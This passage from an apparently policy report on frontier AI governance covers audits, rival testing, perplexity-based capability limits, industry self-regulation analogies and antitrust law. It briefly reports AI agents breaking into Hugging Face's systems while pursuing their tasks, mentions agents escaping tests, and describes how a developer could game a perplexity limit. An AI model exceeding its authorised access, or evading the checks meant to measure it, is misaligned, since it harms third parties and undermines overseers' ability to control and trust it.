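Who picks the assessor also matters. Anthropic's proposals include assigning assessors to companies at random. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strict assessor catches 80 percent of violations and a lenient one catches 40 percent. Companies that can choose will tend to choose the lenient one. Random assignment raises the average chance of being caught to 60 percent. In the two-company model from the previous section, with the same small reward from customers, a penalty of 14 would then keep a company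 careful, whereas with the lenient assessor the penalty would need to be more than 17.

In September, Musk proposed that rival AI companies test one another's models before release (Abdullahi, 2026, *Elon Musk's AI Safety Plan*). Rivals would make good testers because they have the skill to test a frontier model, which few other organisations do, and no reason to be lenient. A company that tests a competitor's model also doesn't have to take anyone's word for the result. OpenAI and Anthropic set a small precedent in 2025, when they ran alignment tests on each other's models and published their findings.

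But those models were already public. A company testing a competitor's model before release would learn how good it was and roughly when it was coming, and might find reasons to delay it. The developer would suspect this even if the tester was honest. Musk's plan would probably work best with a narrow list of tests agreed in advance and someone neutral to settle disputes, which would make it much like the standards body.

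Microsoft, which didn't sign the September accord, wants the government to do the most important testing. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), published in December, calls for mandatory government tests before the most advanced models are released, in addition to testing by the developer and qualified outsiders. The government would draw on the industry's expertise but keep authority over the requirements. Microsoft also raises the possibility of outlawing the most dangerous capabilities, but asks only for a conversation about it.

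Meta is the main obstacle to any scheme that checks models before release. It would lend the government technical staff and partly trained models, so it isn't opposed to officials seeing its work. But it argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead. If Meta stayed out of a voluntary body, each of the other companies would have to decide whether to keep waiting for tests while Meta released its models, a decision that a common checker is supposed to spare them.

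### A limit on capability, and how to measure it

All of these schemes check whether a model is dangerous. Altman and Brockman's November proposal would instead limit capability. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Competitors would need an indisputable measure of capability to trust such a limit, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity.

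Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one word at a time (strictly, one fragment of a word) and records the probability that it gave to each word that actually came next. For *n* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives four successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would bar companies from going below a set perplexity without showing their safeguards.

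The measure is appealing after the arguments over what each company's framework covered. It's a single number, it takes little computation, and a tester can calculate it during training. If the tester kept the passages secret, a company couldn't train its model to memorise them.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also argued that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

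To illustrate the second objection, suppose the developer of the model above makes it halve the probability of every correct word and spread the removed probability thinly over thousands of irrelevant words. Its perplexity doubles, from 4 to 8, so it appears much less capable. But its most probable word is usually the same as before, so if it always picks that word, its answers barely change. An inspector who saw only the scores would miss this trick, though one with full access to the model might spot it.

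The third objection, also about safety, is that a badly chosen limit might favour a riskier way of building the same capabilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at its work without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company close to the limit could use more of it to keep advancing. But rewarding success can also teach a model to cheat, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to succeed at their tasks.

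Perplexity is also hard to use for limiting how far AI may exceed people. In *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small models of that time predicted text better than people did. AI passed the human level on this measure years before it could do a day of a programmer's work. The companies would have to set the limit relative to existing models and hope that the gap in scores reflected a similar gap in real abilities.

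A limit could still be based on several measures, such as perplexity and the length of task that a model can complete. Using more measures would make the limit harder to game but would give companies more to argue about. So far OpenAI has proposed a kind of limit, and Anthropic has criticised the measure behind it. They haven't agreed on a number or on who would do the measuring.

### Turning promises into law

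A company can already make some of its promises binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A signatory of the September accord could therefore write the accord's four layers into its framework, and would then face a fine of up to $1 million for ignoring them. Illinois now requires an annual outside audit of large developers, which covers much of the accord's third layer whether or not a company signed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

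Kaplan wrote in a December piece that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations, which is California's threshold for a frontier model. If the state counts operations as Kaplan does, its requirement to publish a risk summary with each new frontier model may not apply to some of the most capable models in the world. The same would be true of a federal law that used this threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a competitor with similar methods wouldn't have to.

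Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, while the company was circulating it in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

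The draft was milder than Anthropic's public position. In the statements that Pielemeier and colleagues reviewed, the company wanted an agency with explicit power to block releases, and it opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Requiring a court's approval would make it harder for an administration to block a model because it disliked the company, and Amodei had asked for protection against that. But "imminent" is a strict standard, because officials might have good evidence that a model could escape its developer's control without knowing when it would. A law could let them block the model at once and require a judge to review the decision within, say, two weeks.

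In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for more than is in the leaked draft, including the mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days. For now this is a set of principles for a law. Anthropic also wants a treaty with China to slow AI self-improvement, like the Cold War agreements that limited nuclear missiles.

Other proposals would rely less on the companies' help. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that federal science, defense and health agencies publish a common scale of AI hazards within six months, with required safeguards for each level. The scale would be modeled on how the government already classifies nuclear sites and disease laboratories. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. A common scale would address one of the main weaknesses of the Seoul commitments, which let two companies with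 equally dangerous models set different thresholds and both claim to comply. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, made a similar case for enforceable standards and independent oversight in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*.

Any federal law is unlikely in the short run. At the time of the accord, Duball described Congress as deadlocked and Trump as still opposed to legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said changes in the technology had made the ideas in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. The Democrats' victory in November may change what Congress is willing to pass, but overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

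### What a rival would have reason to believe

Without a federal law, how confident one company can be that another is keeping its promises depends on what was promised. Companies can check a promise to publish something by a certain date without an inspector. On the day of the Paris summit, every company could see which others had published a framework, and the companies' record on that promise was respectable.

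Someone has to check promises about what happens inside a company. METR now has people inside Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI, which may be the most useful development here, although nobody planned it as a joint commitment. If METR applied the same tests at both companies and published a clear verdict on each, either company could learn whether the other was keeping its safeguards in place without learning how its models worked. Anthropic keeps METR's embedded team apart from the rest of METR to protect Anthropic's secrets, which makes comparison harder but not impossible. The arrangement would be much more useful if Google, Meta and xAI joined and if no company could end METR's access after a bad report.

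A promise to go slower is the hardest to believe, because a company that breaks it gains the most and may be months ahead before anyone notices. None of the four joint commitments contains such a promise, and the September accord provides no way to check one. Companies that wanted to make it would need a shared measure of progress, an inspector who could see unreleased models, and a penalty large enough to matter to a company with billions in revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to argue in public about the shared measure.

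## Evidence from chemicals, nuclear power, finance and privacy law

The AI companies made their first joint promises only in July 2023, too recently to show whether such promises last. Other industries have longer records. Economists have spent decades measuring how environmental rules affect factories, and chemical companies, nuclear utilities and stockbrokers have all set up bodies to police themselves. None of these industries is much like frontier AI, so the comparisons need care, but we can learn from why some of their schemes worked and others failed.

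### Do strict rules make companies less competitive?

Porter and van der Linde (1995), in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, disputed economists' long-held assumption that a rule forcing a company to spend money must put it behind rivals who don't face the rule. They argued that this is true only if companies have already found every profitable improvement. But managers have limited attention, and pollution is often material that the company paid for and wasted. A strict rule can therefore lead engineers to find savings they had overlooked, and those savings might even exceed the cost of complying.

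In one of Porter and van der Linde's examples, regulators made Dow Chemical close some wastewater ponds, and the company responded by redesigning a process for $250,000, which saved it $2.4 million a year. But Porter and van der Linde relied on case studies, which may overrepresent successes, and admitted that nobody had tabulated such savings across industry. One of their success stories, a dye factory that saved $740,000 a year, has since closed.

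Economists now call this idea the Porter hypothesis and distinguish three versions. The weak version holds that rules make companies innovate. The strong version holds that this innovation covers the cost of complying and leaves the companies more competitive. The narrow version holds that flexible rules, which set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it, work better than rules that prescribe a technology.

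The weak version can be true even if the strong one is false. For example, Anthropic made its safety filters much cheaper to run, but a model without filters would still cost less to run.

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* that savings like Dow's were special cases. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they pointed out that the United States spent $102 billion on pollution control in 1992 and got back less than $2 billion in savings. Porter and van der Linde thought figures like these missed many benefits, because a company can easily report the price of a scrubber but may never trace the savings from a redesigned process. They also blamed American rules for prescribing technologies. That criticism may be fair, but it makes the strong version hard to test, since its supporters can attribute any bad result to a badly designed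 rule.

Later evidence mostly favours the weak version. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017), a review of the research, found that environmental rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run, especially in the most polluting industries, but that these effects are small compared with ordinary trends in production. The rules also lead to cleaner technology, but the benefits don't seem to outweigh the costs for regulated companies.

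In the largest study of productivity that Dechezleprêtre and Sato describe, Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson used 1.2 million observations of American factories from 1972 to 1993. Counties whose air fails a federal standard face much stricter rules than other counties, so they could compare factories in the two groups. Polluting plants in the strict counties became 4.8 percent less productive relative to the others, and almost all of the loss came in the first year. The direct costs were also modest. Dechezleprêtre and Sato report that American manufacturers spent an average of 0.4 percent of turnover on complying with environmental rules in 2005, and paper mills, steelworks and refineries spent about 1 percent.

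*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect, which can mean that the effect was tiny or that the data were too noisy to detect it. Positive effects were more likely for countries and regions than for individual companies or industries, so a country can gain from a rule even if the companies that pay for it don't.

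Reviews disagree about the narrow version of the Porter hypothesis, which concerns flexible rules. Lah and Kotnik (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Porter Hypothesis*, examined 84 highly cited papers and found that most tests confirmed the weak version, while researchers rejected the strong and narrow versions far more often. *Mapping the Evolving Landscape of Porter Hypothesis*, which covers 1,035 publications, found consistent support for both the weak and narrow versions. The European Union's carbon market, a flexible rule that limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits, has a good record. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that the market cut emissions by 10 percent between 2005 and 2012 and that its economic effects were insignificant or positive.

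This research suggests that AI companies can afford disclosure and ordinary testing, which cost a similarly small share of revenue. It provides much less evidence about pacing, because none of the studies examined a rule that stops a company from developing its next product. A steelworks that becomes 5 percent less productive can recover over several years because its customers will still want the same steel, whereas a frontier AI company could lose its lead in a few months.

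The research also concerns only two of the three claims in the first section. Dechezleprêtre and Sato note that if two competitors face identical rules, the rules have no effect on competitiveness. Economists therefore study companies whose rivals face weaker rules, and their findings are evidence about the solo and outsider claims. The shared claim is nearly true by definition, provided the rules affect both companies equally.

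### Responsible Care, a code without inspectors

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In 1989 the industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes that every member had to adopt.

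The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose by how much and could comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress every year. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

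King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the scheme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which factories must report their emissions. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's reported pollution with their estimate for a facility of its size and products. This kept a factory from looking badly run merely because it was large or made products that cause a lot of pollution to manufacture.

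Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. No test showed that membership helped, but King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the scheme made its members worse. When they controlled for lasting differences between companies, the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

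The chemical industry as a whole improved faster after 1990, but the acceleration came from companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the scheme may have turned public attention towards non-members. They also warn that such a code can act as a "smoke screen" by making careful and careless companies look alike.

The industry later changed the scheme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the findings by saying that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with helping Responsible Care fulfil its promise. King added that the more successful schemes often use outsiders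 to check on members, and that effective ones also discipline members through outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation.

The AI companies' Seoul commitments have the same weakness as the original codes, since each company decides which risks are intolerable. The White House accord has stronger terms because it requires an outside auditor. But King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the government made every large factory report its emissions, whether or not it was a member. AI has no equivalent public register, so outsiders might not be able to tell if an AI scheme were failing as Responsible Care did.

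### INPO, and why nuclear operators listened to it

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of each other*, Rees drew on well over 100 interviews to describe how INPO changed an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The title refers to the utilities' discovery that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

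INPO inspects and grades plants, recommends improvements and spreads good practice. It relies mainly on peer pressure, but insurance also gives utilities reasons to follow its advice. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains that a utility must belong to INPO to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities jointly own. The insurer uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant can pay more.

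INPO's strongest threat is to involve the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice shared its private assessments with the agency, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Trout describes how INPO used a leak to the agency to force out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer. Plant owners therefore have more reason to heed a warning from INPO than a fellow member's disapproval.

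Insurance alone was not enough, because the utilities already had insurance against claims from the public when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, thinks customers are more likely to watch one another when they own the insurer, because they pay for one another's accidents.

A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and the case ended abruptly. INPO also keeps its grades from the public, so without the federal regulator it would not count as public accountability.

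The evidence for INPO is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every American nuclear operator belonged to INPO, so Rees had no non-members to compare them with, and government rules were changing at the same time. The regulator also had clear flaws. In the 1990s POGO, a group that investigates government failures, complained in *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* that the agency had not verified 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators said they had made.

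After the 2010 oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered whether the oil industry should copy INPO. It found that the American Petroleum Institute (API), which wrote the industry's safety standards, was also its main lobbyist. Industry officials told the commission that the API's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The government had based its own rules on those standards. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked offshore was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters, although many of the same companies operated in both. The commission saw this as a sign that culture and regulation mattered more than the inherent dangers of drilling.

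Claims Journal (2010) reported that any new oil industry body would have supplemented strong federal regulation. The commission also saw obstacles to copying INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* notes that only 26 utilities owned all the American reactors, on 66 sites, which made the utilities easier to organise than the oil industry.

Frontier AI and nuclear power both have few companies, and those companies know more about their technology than the government does. But nuclear utilities in the 1980s were mostly local monopolies, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs had to buy power elsewhere but didn't lose its customers to the utility in the next state.

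In the two-company model above, this means *d*, the business a careful company loses to a fast rival, was close to zero. If *d* is zero and the other numbers stay the same, each company prefers to be careful even without a penalty. The utilities' main problem may therefore have been that they didn't know how to run their plants safely, which inspections and advice can fix. AI companies also have a lot to learn about safety, but they face a much stronger temptation to ignore advice.

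Aviation shows that companies can compete hard and still become much safer. According to the oil spill commission, major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew ten- to twentyfold. A federal agency oversees aircraft safety, and people stop flying if too many planes crash, so airlines and aircraft makers didn't rely on peer pressure. AI companies have no regulator with comparable powers, and their customers have less reason to fear accidents that mostly harm other people.

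### FINRA, a self-regulator with legal powers

FINRA, the model for Demis Hassabis's proposed AI standards body, supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and over 600,000 brokers. It dates from 2007, when two older self-regulators merged, and answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

FINRA has powers that Responsible Care never had. Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which inspects them and can fine firms or bar people from the industry. In June 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million in compensation to customers, FINRA's largest penalty at the time. The two payments equaled about 4 percent of Robinhood's revenue that year.

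These powers haven't kept dishonest advisers out. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru analysed the disclosure records of about 1.2 million financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 percent of that half found another job in the industry within a year.

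FINRA deserves some credit for these findings because it publishes the disclosure records that made the research possible. But many repeat offenders stayed in business even though FINRA had those records. Every American brokerage firm of this kind must belong to FINRA, so nobody can say how much worse the industry would be without it.

Some critics think that a watchdog paid by its industry will be too lenient. In 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board found that its examiners had missed chances to investigate Allen Stanford's $7 billion fraud, despite warnings from several sources. Others object to a private organisation having so much power over its members. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body that could keep a company's models off the American market might need similar government review.

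Another part of finance offers better evidence on who should do the checking. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 moved supervision of mid-sized investment advisers from the SEC to state regulators. In *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, Ben Charoenwong, Alan Kwan and Tarik Umar compared these advisers with larger ones who stayed under the SEC. Complaints against the mid-sized advisers rose by 30 to 40 percent relative to the larger ones, and rose more in states whose regulators had fewer resources. This suggests that a check can lose much of its value if the people doing it are overstretched. That is a serious concern when METR has six people inside Anthropic.

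FINRA's methods may work less well for AI because financial misconduct is frequent and each case is usually small. A financial regulator can learn from thousands of complaints and punish repeat offenders, but an AI company's worst accident might be its first. Thousands of firms also fund FINRA, whereas an AI body might depend on five or six. If five companies paid equal shares and one left, the body would lose a fifth of its budget, which could make it reluctant to anger any of them.

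### Who bears the cost

Rules that barely affect an industry's leaders can hurt its other companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations use personal data, took effect in May 2018 and covers companies of every size. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the law caused about a third of available apps to leave the store and that launches of new apps fell by half.

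The researchers estimated that the law would in the long run reduce what users gain from apps by about a third, before counting any benefit to privacy. Much of this loss is hard to see because it comes from apps that were never launched. If developers can't predict which apps will succeed, halving the number of launches also prevents some apps that would have succeeded. But the law affected so many apps at once that the researchers had no obvious unaffected group for comparison, so their results depend heavily on the timing of the changes.

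The law also helped some large companies relative to their rivals, at least for a while. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. A week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small ones, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising.

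*Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, by Christian Peukert and colleagues, reports a similar pattern across more than 110,000 websites. All the suppliers lost business under the privacy law, but Google lost relatively less, so its market share grew.

Environmental rules have also protected established companies. Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite research finding that the 1990 amendments to the American Clean Air Act added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a new cement plant but didn't raise the running costs of existing ones. Another study they cite, covering 23 countries, found that the most productive companies gained the most from stricter rules, while less productive ones lost out. By one estimate, the average worker in a newly regulated industry also lost earnings worth 20 percent of their previous pay, mainly through unemployment.

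This is encouraging for a frontier company that wants to accept rules and stay competitive, but it also supports the critics who fear regulatory capture. American AI laws reduce the danger by sparing smaller developers the heavier duties, but they can't control what customers do. Websites chose to drop small suppliers, presumably because a well-known company seemed safer. Businesses might likewise avoid small AI developers if only the largest had audits to show them.

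### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The table compares the three self-policing schemes with frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | FINRA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders inspect every member | No | Yes | Yes | Only at some companies |
| Breaking the rules is expensive | No | Yes, through insurance and the regulator | Yes, through fines and bans | Potentially in the EU, rarely in the US |
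| A government regulator stands behind the scheme | Not behind the codes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Every company has to take part | No | In effect, to get insurance | Yes, with few exceptions | No |
| One company's failure hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | Partly |
| Members don't compete for customers | No | Mostly true | No | No |

Shared reputation can't be enough to make self-policing work. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, and fear of another Bhopal led them to create Responsible Care, but it didn't make them follow the codes. INPO's members had similar fears, and also faced inspections, higher premiums and a regulator that could close their plants. Because all of these pressures applied at once, we can't tell from INPO's history which mattered most. The evidence from investment advisers gives some reason to think well-funded inspection was among the most important.

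Frontier AI has few companies, which makes it easier for them to watch one another. Inspections are improving but incomplete, and the companies that have agreed to them could still end them. The US government does put pressure on companies, but unpredictably, as in the summer of 2026.

AI companies share the consequences of an accident less fully than nuclear utilities did. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI's rivals also faced new demands from the White House. But if an accident forces one AI company to withdraw its best model, the others can sell their models to its customers, whereas utilities could not take on another utility's customers when its reactor failed.

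Trout expects that a serious AI accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did. He considers the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that leading AI companies founded in 2023, an early version of INPO. Trout would also require the largest developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they jointly own. This requirement could meet several of the missing conditions, because every company would have to take part, admit the insurer's inspectors and pay more if its safeguards were poor.

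Such an insurer would have to set premiums for disasters that have never happened. Only a handful of members would share its costs, and the largest losses could bankrupt them all. It might still prevent accidents it couldn't afford to cover, but only if its inspectors could refuse to insure a member's next model and the law then stopped that member from releasing it.

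## When competition law allows rivals to agree on safety

If the leading AI companies jointly owned an insurer and it refused to cover one member's next model, a safety engineer might welcome the check, but an antitrust lawyer would see competitors keeping a rival's product off the market.

Members of a cartel agree to sell less than they would if they competed, and each accepts the limit because the others do. As with a safety agreement, no company loses ground to its rivals when the same limits bind them all, but customers lose. Suppose two AI companies each train three new models a year at $500 million apiece, then agree to train only two. Each saves $500 million a year. Their subscribers keep paying $20 a month, because neither company offers anything better, and they wait longer for each improvement, even if the companies had an excellent reason to slow down.

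### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and most agreements to limit output, as illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves that companies made such an agreement, their reasons for making it are no defense.

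Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so Anthropic could delay its own training by six weeks without any risk of violating it. Companies that make an illegal agreement owe their victims three times the harm. Suppose 20 million people pay for AI subscriptions and a jury decides that an illegal slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less. The harm would be $240 million a year, and the companies would owe $720 million for each year of the slowdown. The maximum penalty for one violation of California's AI law is $1 million. In this example, a company takes a far bigger legal risk by making a strong safety promise with its rivals than by breaking one it made alone.

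In 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected a defense similar to one the companies might raise, that their slowdown made people safer. The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from bidding against one another on price. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts the society's argument that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The Court reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, so an industry couldn't escape the law by arguing that competition was bad in its own case.

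Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies than to the engineers, because an AI catastrophe could be enormous and would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from the companies. The second reason does less to distinguish the two cases, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The companies would do better to stress that their agreement is narrow. The engineers banned all competitive bidding, whereas a pause that starts when a model fails a test affects only certain models and ends when someone fixes the problem.

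### Five agreements, from incident reports to capability limits

Sharing incident reports carries the least risk. If Anthropic tells OpenAI how an agent escaped from a test, OpenAI can fix the same flaw, and neither has promised to sell less. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, thought that sharing information about cyber threats was very unlikely to reduce competition. They reasoned, according to Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), that this information is usually technical and quite unlike prices or business plans. An AI company would have to be careful about what else it put in the report, because a description of an unreleased model's abilities could show a rival how fast it needs to move.

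Adopting a common test is also fairly safe legally, because competitors routinely write technical standards together and courts usually apply the rule of reason to them. But companies can use a safety standard to shut out a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied to their conduct. AI companies could do something similar by writing a test that only a company with hundreds of safety researchers could run. Their legal risk would be lower if outsiders helped write the test and each company stayed free to decide what to do about its own result.

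The legal risk rises when companies agree not to release models that fail a safety test, because each is promising its competitors that it will keep a product off the market. It helps that the promise covers only models with a known problem, which a careful company might have held back anyway. Felstead considers separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor more defensible than a contract among the companies. Separate contracts help less if one company's failed test forces its rivals to stop too, as in coordinated pausing, because one company's result still restricts what another can sell.

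An agreement to delay releases is harder to defend because it also holds back models that have passed every test. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of several companies that might be willing to let the government examine their new models for more than 30 days, as long as none had to wait alone. They would need to coordinate, and a court might treat that as a limit on output.

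Felstead also points out that the features that make a pause work also make it easier to prove in court. A contract with inspections and a fixed penalty would be evidence of both the agreement and its exact terms. A vague promise with no inspections is much safer legally but also much easier to break.

A limit on capability growth is probably the riskiest of the five, because AI companies compete mainly by improving their models. It would affect every customer for as long as it lasted. OpenAI's proposed limits should be easier to defend than a fixed speed limit, because a company could go beyond them by showing that it had adequate safeguards. Even so, four customers have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow down.

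### The lawsuit over the September slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published the first "We Must Pace the Frontier" essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the subscribers argue that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of paid AI subscriptions. They want triple damages and an order stopping the alleged agreement.

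The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives said in public and have no leaked emails or secret witnesses, according to Stan (2026) in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as its acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day Lehane said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk and went ahead anyway. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they may not need to after *Professional Engineers*.

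The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and several chief executives saying that AI should slow down may not amount to one. They also have to show that the agreement hurt them. METR found in November that AI was still improving rapidly, so the companies can argue that customers lost nothing. The plaintiffs could reply that progress would have been even faster without the agreement, which is hard to prove or disprove. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the case was still at an early stage as of 3 October, and no court had allowed the four to sue on behalf of other subscribers.

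### What changes when a statute requires it

Felstead argues that most of the antitrust problem would disappear if Congress ordered frontier companies to stop at certain levels of capability, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Each company would have a duty to the government and wouldn't need a promise from its rivals. But a statute protects companies only when they do what it requires, so they could still face antitrust liability if they agreed among themselves to do more.

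| Agreement | Risk without a statute | What a federal statute could require | What would still be risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Each company reports to an agency, which passes on the lessons | Discussing prices or release plans |
| Adopting a common test | Low, if the test is fair | Each company runs a test the agency has approved | Designing the test to exclude a rival |
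| Holding back models that fail | Uncertain | No company may release a failing model | Agreeing on a stricter pass mark than the law's |
| Delaying releases | High | Each company waits a fixed number of days | Agreeing to wait longer, or on who releases first |
| Limiting the growth of capability | Very high | No company may pass a limit without permission | Agreeing to stay well below the limit |

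Government encouragement gives much less protection than a legal requirement. Neither the 30-day federal review nor the White House accord obliges companies to do anything, so a company that agreed with its rivals to go further could hardly claim that the law required it.

State laws are harder to assess. The Supreme Court lets a state replace competition with regulation, but only if the state has clearly chosen to do so. If private companies run the scheme, the state must also actively supervise them. A state that told AI companies to set a speed limit among themselves, without supervising them, could therefore expose them to a federal lawsuit.

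### Guidance, letters and standards bodies

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on how competitors may work together. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, voted against the withdrawal. On 23 February 2026, the two agencies asked the public whether they should write new guidelines. A former FTC general counsel, in a comment for the Mercatus Center, called the inquiry "timely and welcome". The agencies could use new guidelines to state that they will judge a narrow, test-based pause by the rule of reason. The guidelines would not bind state officials or private plaintiffs, so they wouldn't have prevented the September lawsuit.

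A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to sue. This suits a detailed plan, such as a contract with a shared auditor, but the answer often takes months, which is too slow for an emergency. Private plaintiffs can still sue after the department issues a letter.

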